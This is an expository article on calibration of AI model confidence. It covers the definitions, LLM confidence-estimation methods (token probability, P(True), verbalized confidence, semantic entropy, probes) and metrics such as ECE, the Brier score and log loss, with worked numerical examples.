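# Calibration of AI model confidence: single predictions, whole models and deployment-like data

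## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

Many AI models give each prediction a confidence, which is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the prediction is correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting and the psychology of judgement, and it applies in the same form to image classifiers, medical risk models and language models that answer questions.

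Calibration matters because people base decisions on a model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated health care, where control should pass to a human doctor whenever a diagnostic network has low confidence. A hospital using this rule has to choose a cut-off, say 0.9, and the choice makes sense only if 0.9 corresponds to a known error rate.

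### One prediction at 90%

Suppose a classifier predicts "pneumonia" from a chest X-ray with a confidence of 0.9. Further tests then establish whether the patient has pneumonia, and so whether the prediction was correct. Because the answer is either yes or no, it is not obvious what would make 0.9 the right confidence rather than 0.8 or 0.99.

The standard answer looks beyond this patient to all the other predictions that received the same figure. If the classifier has attached 0.9 to 1,000 predictions and about 900 of them were correct, then 0.9 was the right figure to attach. Written as a formula, a model is perfectly calibrated when

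P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the share of correct predictions among those with confidence p, and the formula requires that share to equal p. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should be correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that state a probability of being right along with their answer.

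Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy for every p, not just on average. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 70 are correct. Its average confidence is 0.75 and it is right 75% of the time, but it is still miscalibrated because neither 0.9 nor 0.6 matches the share of correct predictions at that level.

Confidence is also specific to the label the model predicts, which matters when there are only two labels. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) is about models that check whether a text contains a hallucination, meaning fabricated content. Each model returns the probability that it does, and the prediction is "yes" if that probability exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The confidence is the probability of the predicted label. By the same convention, a classifier that gives pneumonia a probability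 of 0.1 predicts "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.9.

A miscalibrated model can be overconfident or underconfident. Psychologists defined these terms for human judges before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 to many statements. The person is overconfident if only 70% of those statements turn out to be true, and underconfident if 95% do. Overconfidence in this technical sense, unlike the everyday one, depends on how confidence compares with accuracy. A model that reports 0.99 is not overconfident if it is right 99 times in 100, but a model that reports 0.6 is overconfident if it is right half the time.

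### Confidence, accuracy and calibration are separate

Confidence, accuracy and calibration measure different things. Confidence is how sure the model is of a single prediction. Accuracy is the share of all its predictions that are correct. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often its predictions are correct at each confidence level, so it is the measure of whether the confidence figures should be believed. The X-ray classifier could report 0.9 for one patient, be right for 70% of all patients, and be right for 80% of the patients to whom it gives 0.9. A doctor who sees 0.9 on the screen needs the 80% figure, which cannot be worked out from the other two.

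A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, designed in 1998, with a more recent 110-layer ResNet. Both classified images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

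Calibration can also change when accuracy barely does. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, compares two models for the same two-label task that differ in their training objective. Their accuracies are 83.8% and 83.4%, but the slightly less accurate model is noticeably better calibrated.

### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

Calibration by itself is a weak requirement. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky is calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. The forecaster is only repeating the long-run frequency of rain, called the base rate. Dawid uses this case in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* to show that calibration is not sufficient for good forecasts. A survey of the theory by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*,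 makes the same point about any predictor that always outputs the average.

The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct predictions than to wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A model that always reports the same confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, no better than chance. A model whose correct answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones scores 1.

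Three invented classifiers show how independent these properties are. Each makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right.

| Classifier | Confidence reported | Correct at that confidence | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 on 500, 0.65 on 500 | 475 of 500, 325 of 500 | yes | 0.73 |
| C | 0.95 on 800, 0.90 on 200 | 800 of 800, 0 of 200 | no | 1.00 |

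Classifier A is like the base-rate forecaster, except that it reports its own average accuracy instead of the frequency of rain. Its confidence of 0.80 is calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer find the 200 wrong predictions. Classifier C separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, but every prediction it makes with 0.90 confidence is wrong. Classifier B is calibrated and also somewhat useful for sorting, since a reviewer who checks only the 500 predictions at 0.65 will catch 175 of the 200 errors.

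*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a real case close to classifier A. On some of the paper's datasets, an AI system's confidence was well calibrated on average but much the same for correct and incorrect predictions. Finlay and colleagues report AUROC as well as expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because a model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy can have an excellent ECE.

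Other scores do penalise the base-rate forecaster. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten rain forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. His score, now called the Brier score, is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In his version, it ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19, whereas a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42.

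Calibration is useful, even though an uninformative forecast can have it, because it lets a person use the forecast probabilities as they stand. Gopalan and Hu consider someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without it. If the probability of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for taking the umbrella and 0.9 × p for leaving it, so it is worth taking whenever p is 0.1 or more. If the forecast is calibrated and the person has no other information, following this rule is the best policy, even if the forecast is far from the best possible. This may not hold for a miscalibrated forecast. For example, if it rains on only 5% of the days with a 15% forecast, taking the umbrella on those days gives an average loss of 0.095, compared with 0.045 for leaving it. The person would need to know about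 the miscalibration to correct for it.

### What a single outcome can show

Whether or not the tests find pneumonia in the patient with the 0.9, that single result cannot show whether the classifier's confidence was sound. Lichtenstein and colleagues make the same argument with a probability of 0.7. One false proposition does not invalidate the assessment, but if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the assessments.

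A single prediction gives little evidence about whether the classifier is calibrated. Suppose its predictions at 0.9 come true either 90% of the time, as they should, or only 60% of the time. A correct prediction has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so observing one favours calibration by only 1.5 to 1. A wrong prediction favours overconfidence by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof. A hundred independent predictions give much stronger evidence. A calibrated classifier would get about 90 right, with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 60 would be ten standard deviations too low. A single error can disprove calibration only when the stated confidence is exactly 1.

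We should therefore expect even a good model to make some errors at high confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed answers, reports 6 errors among 819 answers that one system gave in Portuguese with a confidence of 0.97 or more. That is under 1%, but each of the six would have looked nearly certain to a user who saw only that answer.

For this reason researchers check calibration over groups of predictions. They usually have to group predictions with similar rather than identical confidence, because a model may output a value such as 0.9013 only once. Guo and colleagues note that when confidence is on a continuous scale, no finite sample is enough to calculate the probability in the formula exactly, so any published calibration figure is an estimate. A result for a group also does not necessarily hold for each prediction in it.

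### Origins in weather forecasting and psychology

Weather forecasters were the first to face the problem in this form, because they issue many forecasts and learn the outcome within a day or so. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that each forecast carry a number for its reliability. Brier, at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and he also compared the stated probabilities with the observed frequency of rain. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. People in other settings did worse. A review by Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most tasks, and ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of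 the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time. In 1982 Dawid gave the definition that later writers often repeat, that 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30% should occur in the long run. He added that this approach doesn't require anyone to settle the "true" probability of rain on a given day.

### Which cases, and which users

The formula for calibration does not specify which cases to count. Gopalan and Hu specify them by defining a predictor as calibrated under a particular distribution, or mix of inputs and outcomes. The distribution that matters to a user is the deployment distribution, which consists of the inputs, conditions and outcomes the model encounters in use. An X-ray classifier whose confidence of 0.9 is accurate for patients at the hospital that tested it may be overconfident at a clinic with different patients or a different scanner, even though the classifier is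 unchanged.

Users often see an explanation next to the confidence. A feature attribution is a set of numbers for how much each input feature, such as a region of the X-ray or the patient's temperature, contributed to the prediction. A written reason is a passage, typically from a language model, that gives grounds for the answer.

Confidence and explanations can both affect trust, which is what a user believes about a system, and reliance, which is whether the user acts on its output. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a radiologist with little trust in a classifier may still follow it at the end of a long shift. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Guo and colleagues argue that good confidence estimates help establish a network's trustworthiness with users because people have a natural intuition for probabilities. Their experiments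 tested only networks, so they don't show how confidence estimates affect users' trust.

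## How a model produces a confidence for one prediction

An image classifier calculates a confidence as part of predicting each label. A language model calculates a probability for every piece of text it writes, but that is not the probability that its answer is true. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be true, and these can give very different results for the same answer.

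### Classifiers: softmax and ensembles

The last layer of a neural classifier produces a number for each label, called a logit, which can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits for k labels are g₁, …, gₖ, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (exp(g₁) + … + exp(gₖ)).

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose an X-ray classifier chooses between pneumonia, another disease and no disease, and the logits are 4, 1.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1, which add up to 60.1, so the classifier predicts pneumonia with a confidence of 54.6 / 60.1, or 0.91.

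The formula guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Training determines whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.91 are right about 91% of the time, and Wang explains why they often are not. The usual training objective rewards a network for giving the right label a probability close to 1. Once the network classifies its training examples correctly, it can still improve its score by becoming more confident about them. Doubling the three logits, for example, raises pneumonia from 0.91 to 0.99 without changing the prediction. The extra confidence carries over to new cases, where the network makes more mistakes. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by a single number. The softmax also distributes all the probability among the available labels, so the network would assign probabilities to the diagnoses even for a photograph of a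 cat.

An ensemble is a set of models that do the same task. In the standard version, developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities:

P(label) = (P₁(label) + … + P_K(label)) / K.

Networks that agree on familiar inputs often differ on unfamiliar ones, and averaging then lowers the confidence. If five networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50, the ensemble's confidence is 0.80. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to make each prediction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, describes a version that needs less computation because it attaches several small sets of extra weights to one shared model. Averaging doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. If most of the pneumonia X-rays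 in the training data came from one scanner, all five networks may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it applies a softmax to its whole vocabulary, so every token it writes has a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers take the geometric mean instead. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, write it as

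confidence = P(answer | question)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. The choice makes a big difference. Suppose someone asks a model who designed a small town's library, and the model answers with a name of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.93. The geometric mean is 0.93, but the probability of the whole name is 0.93⁵, or about 0.70.

Both figures measure how likely the model is to write these particular words after this question. This differs from the probability that the claim is true, for two reasons. First, the model may have several ways to say the same thing. If it is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each wording has a probability of only about a third, even though the model always names the same city. Second, the model may give a false statement a high probability, for instance because many people repeated it in the documents the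 model learned from. Multiple-choice questions avoid the first problem because the answer is a single letter, but a wrong letter can still have a high probability.

### Asking the model about its own answer

One way to avoid the wording problem is to have the model judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. This method, called P(True), requires a short extra run of the model and access to its token probabilities. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that this kind of probability can handle questions with several correct answers, which the probability of the answer's own tokens cannot.

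The weakness of P(True) is that the same model writes and judges the answer. A model that has learned the wrong architect for the library is likely to judge that name correct. As Ou and colleagues note, the judgement also adds its own uncertainty to that of the answer.

A simpler method is verbalized confidence, in which the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the model writes a number such as "95". This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that returns text. The number is generated like the rest of the reply, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, caution that such figures may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request.

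Training can link a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that uses the Brier score as a penalty, which a model minimises by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. According to the same paper, better prompts alone do not reliably remove overconfidence.

Some models express confidence in words, which then have to be converted to numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that tables recording what people mean by phrases such as "very likely" do not transfer directly to language models. Tao and colleagues instead had a second language model read each response and score its hedging words, such as "probably" and "might".

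### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Sampling methods use this variation. The simplest one asks n times and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer:

confidence = (number of samples with the most common answer) / n.

If seven of ten samples name the same architect, the confidence is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text, but the model must generate ten answers instead of one. The estimate is also imprecise, because even if the model names that architect 70% of the time in the long run, the share in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so six or eight matching answers would be unsurprising.

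Counting works for names and numbers, but two sentences with the same meaning rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping samples by meaning. A second model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other. The method then adds up the probability of each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates the entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

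Suppose ten full-sentence answers are all worded differently, but seven name one architect, two name another and one names a third. If each wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. Grouping the answers by meaning, with each answer weighted equally, lowers the entropy to 0.80. The grouped entropy would be 0 if all ten named the same architect.

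Because entropy is not a probability of being right, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts it to a confidence that is 1 when entropy is 0 and approaches 0 as entropy rises. This preserves the ranking of the answers but does not make the confidences calibrated. Grouping also takes extra computation, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) avoids by using only the share of the most consistent answer.

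Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can miss a wrong answer that the model has learned and repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, drew 15 more samples for each, and counted the error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

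For Llama 3.1 8B on these questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This drop was almost inevitable, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having no variation in meaning. Methods that do not depend on repeated samples give stronger evidence that these errors are hard to detect. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probability and from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True).

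### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is correct. To train one, researchers collect answers from the model, label each as right or wrong, and record its activations. Tan and colleagues used the activations at the answer's last token, from whichever layer worked best on held-out data. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but the method needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

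Probes did better than the other methods in the same experiments, but they were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones. On the science questions, their AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to 0.73 when the probe was trained on trivia questions instead. A probe may therefore partly learn what errors look like in its own training set.

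A second language model can supply some of the missing information. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read the answer and combined a probe on that model's activations with the original probe, which raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Access and cost

The choice of method often depends on how much access the model's provider allows. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that commercial providers often restrict access to token probabilities. Of the 27 methods for language models in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need some access to the model's internals and the other 11 work from its text alone.

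| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Output probabilities | None |
| Ensemble | Ability to train several models | Training and running every model |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra run |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Sample agreement | Text only | One full answer per sample |
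| Semantic entropy | Text, and usually token probabilities | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | Training once, then almost none |

### Uncertain data and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the input does not settle the answer. Two radiologists may disagree about a blurred X-ray, and training the model further would not make the image clearer. Researchers call this data (aleatoric) uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because the model has not learned enough, for instance about a disease that was rare in its training data. This is model (epistemic) uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it. Calibration does not depend on the distinction, but someone who wants to improve the prediction needs to know whether to take a sharper image or collect more training cases.

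Softmax probabilities mainly reflect data uncertainty. A network trained on many blurred images with conflicting labels learns to give such images middling probabilities, but nothing in the softmax formula lowers its confidence for an unfamiliar image. Ensembles reflect both data uncertainty and lack of knowledge, and comparing the individual networks' outputs helps to distinguish the two. If five networks all give pneumonia a probability of 0.80, their agreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If their probabilities range from 0.50 to 0.98, the average may be the same, but the spread suggests a lack of knowledge.

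The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate for language models. Samples will vary both when a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a city in France", and when the model has not learned the answer, such as who designed the library. Neither semantic entropy, which removes differences in wording, nor token probability can distinguish these cases. P(True) and verbalized confidence concern one particular answer, so in principle they can stay high when several answers would be correct. A probe responds to whatever distinguished right from wrong answers in its training data.

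Researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, say that sample agreement captures a form of model uncertainty. Ou and colleagues link it mainly to the input and to the randomness in choosing tokens. They think splitting uncertainty into data and model uncertainty is too crude for language models.

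### One answer with three figures

Suppose the model answers the library question with a five-token name. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.93, the model states a confidence of 95%, and the same name appears in 7 of 10 samples. A system that shows only answers with a confidence above 0.9 would show this answer if it used token probability or stated confidence, but withhold it if it used sample agreement.

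The 0.93 and the 7 in 10 can be consistent because the first is measured per token and the second per answer. A mean of 0.93 over five tokens gives the whole name a probability of 0.70, so about seven in ten samples should repeat it if sampling uses the model's original probabilities. The stated 95% cannot be calculated from either figure.

This one answer doesn't show which figure is calibrated, or whether the name is right. Testing calibration would mean checking many answers with a token probability near 0.93, many stated with 95% confidence, and many that recur in 7 of 10 samples. These would be different groups of answers, so all three methods could be calibrated even though they give different figures for the library. It is also possible that none of them is. Methods that give a set of answers or a range of probabilities, such as conformal sets and Venn-Abers intervals, need checked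 answers too.

### How the methods compare in experiments

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared several confidence methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and found that stated confidence did badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model stated an average confidence of 99% but got 65% right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, so it barely separated right from wrong answers, while the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.84. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence, 0.79 for sample agreement and 0.84 for answer probability.

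The calibration results from this study are harder to interpret. The researchers rescaled the answer probabilities to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset, so an answer's score depended on the other answers in the set. Accuracy also varied between methods, from 50% to 61% on TriviaQA, which can itself change ECE. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models give every answer a confidence of 1, the more accurate one has the lower ECE.

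Stated confidence did better in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. In mathematics, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71, about the same as agreement between two samples. With eight samples, agreement reached 0.79 and the average stated confidence reached 0.81. Combining the two with equal weight gave 0.84 with only two samples, and the combination also did best in science and the humanities. However, AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, because stated figures are often on the wrong scale and agreement is too coarse.

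A model's confidence also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They presented each option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model they tested, the differences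 on the three measures were 8, 11 and 22 points.

The MMLU test is somewhat artificial because it presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including three wrong ones that the model might never have chosen. But the difference also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points depending on the task and method. As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. On MMLU this reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average but did not remove the overconfidence. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be correct, but they added up to between 135% and 243%, down from 198% to 315%.

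Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions in a chat. When they used the probability of the answer letter as confidence, ECE was on average 16 points higher in the chat versions. Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions: further training improved both calibration and AUROC. But they measured confidence differently, by averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including a short piece of reasoning. The two results may therefore both be right, and anyone who claims that a certain kind of training makes a model overconfident needs to specify how they measured confidence.

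## How the calibration of a whole model is measured

To measure a model's calibration, researchers run it on test cases with known answers and compare its confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. They usually combine the differences into a single number. The calculation is short, but several choices in it can change the result, and researchers keep proposing new metrics. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major ones.

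### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 test predictions and reports only three different confidences.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 114 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three of this classifier's points lie below the diagonal, so it is overconfident at every level. An underconfident model's points would lie above the diagonal.

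Most models report many different confidences, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence instead of its midpoint. If a model reports 0.99 for every prediction in the bin from 0.9 to 1 and gets 95% of them right, a point at the midpoint would lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and hide an overconfidence of 0.04.

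A reader of the diagram also needs to know how many predictions each bin contains. With 200 predictions at 0.60, a calibrated classifier's accuracy would vary from one test to another with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so an accuracy of 0.57 is consistent with calibration. The gap at 0.80 is more than three standard deviations and the gap at 0.95 is about five, so the classifier is clearly overconfident at those two levels.

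The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number of predictions. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.055. The largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, is 0.08. Guo and colleagues suggest using it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, the largest gap often comes from a bin with very few predictions.

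Comparing a model's average confidence with its overall accuracy can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on some predictions can cancel out underconfidence on others. In the example, the difference is 0.835 − 0.78 = 0.055, the same as the ECE, but only because the classifier is overconfident at every level. Another classifier might make 500 predictions at 0.9 confidence and 500 at 0.7, and get 80% right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 0.8, so the difference would be 0. Its ECE would be 0.1, because it is overconfident by 0.1 on the first group and underconfident by 0.1 on the second.

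### The Brier score and its three parts

Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. When the outcome is simply whether a prediction was correct, the score is

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This version runs from 0 to 1, half the range of Brier's original. A correct prediction at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Over all 1,000 predictions the average is 0.158.

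That number is hard to interpret alone, but it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.03², or about 0.003. Meteorologists call it reliability, even though lower values are better. If the classifier reported 0.90, 0.72 and 0.57 instead of its three actual figures, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would fall by 0.003.

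Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy of 0.78. The squared differences, weighted in the same way, add up to 0.017. A classifier that gave every prediction the same confidence would have a resolution of 0, because it would have only one group.

Outcome uncertainty is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172. It depends only on the overall accuracy and is highest when half the predictions are correct. The classifier would get a Brier score of 0.172 if it reported 0.78 every time, so using three confidence levels improves its score by only 0.014.

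Since outcome uncertainty makes up most of the score, a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than 0.158, although its confidence is off by 0.05 and is the same for right and wrong predictions. Brier scores are therefore easiest to compare between models with similar accuracy on the same test set.

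The split also requires several predictions at each confidence. If every prediction has a different confidence, each forms its own group, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Lane points out that the resolution and the outcome uncertainty then cancel out, and the calibration error equals the whole score. Researchers can bin the predictions first, but the three parts then depend on the bins and no longer add up exactly to the score.

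### Proper scoring rules and log loss

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Of the predictions at 0.80, 72% are correct. Reporting 0.72 for these predictions gives an average squared error of 0.202, while reporting 0.80 gives 0.208 and reporting 1 gives 0.28. Scoring by the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would reward overconfidence, because reporting 0.72 would give an average error of 0.40 and reporting 1 would give 0.28.

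ECE has a different weakness as a target. If the classifier reported 0.78 for every case, like the base-rate forecaster, its ECE would fall from 0.055 to 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.158 to 0.172.

Log loss is another proper scoring rule and the usual training objective for classifiers. It is the average of −ln p over all predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A correct prediction at 0.95 has a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and a wrong one has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The log loss for the 1,000 predictions is 0.493.

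The two rules differ most on confident errors.

| Confidence in a wrong prediction | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Squared error can never exceed 1, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches 0. If the classifier reported 0.999 instead of 0.95 for its 500 most confident predictions, 50 of which are wrong, its log loss would rise by 35%, to 0.666, while its Brier score would rise by only 2%, to 0.162.

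This severity is useful where a confident error could be disastrous, but Lane notes that a single case can dominate the log loss, which is a problem when some of the answers in the test set are themselves wrong. Language models that state 100% confidence cause the same problem, because one error makes the average infinite. Researchers can cap the confidence below 1, but the result then depends on the cap. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence has a loss of 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999.

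Log loss can also get worse while accuracy gets better. In one phase of training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw its error rate on test images fall from 29% to 27% while its log loss on those images rose. Training in that phase made the network classify more images correctly but made its probabilities worse.

### How bins affect ECE

The classifier with two groups of predictions, at confidence 0.9 and 0.7, has an ECE of 0.1 with ten equal bins. With two bins split at 0.5, both groups fall into the upper bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0.

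Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that any set of bins can understate a model's calibration error. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, so with unlimited test data the binned error is never higher than the true error and may be much lower. They tested this on a recalibrated network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With the usual 15 bins they measured an error of about 0.02, but finer bins suggested that the true error was at least twice as high. Their measure was the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and they found the same pattern for ECE. However, finer bins add chance error, so such an increase may be partly an artefact.

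The number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated, according to earlier experiments reported in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). The paper also gives an extreme example, adapted here to medicine. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the model instead gives 0.51 to every patient who has the disease and 0.49 to every patient who does not, the ECE rises to 0.49, because all the patients at 0.51 are ill and none of those at 0.49 are.

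The binned ECE of this second model is 0.49 with an even number of bins, because a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and 0 with an odd number, because both groups fall in the middle bin. The high figure is defensible, since a doctor who knew what 0.51 meant here would treat it as a certain diagnosis. But a measure that jumps from 0 to 0.49 when every probability changes by 0.01 is a poor guide to how far a model is from being calibrated.

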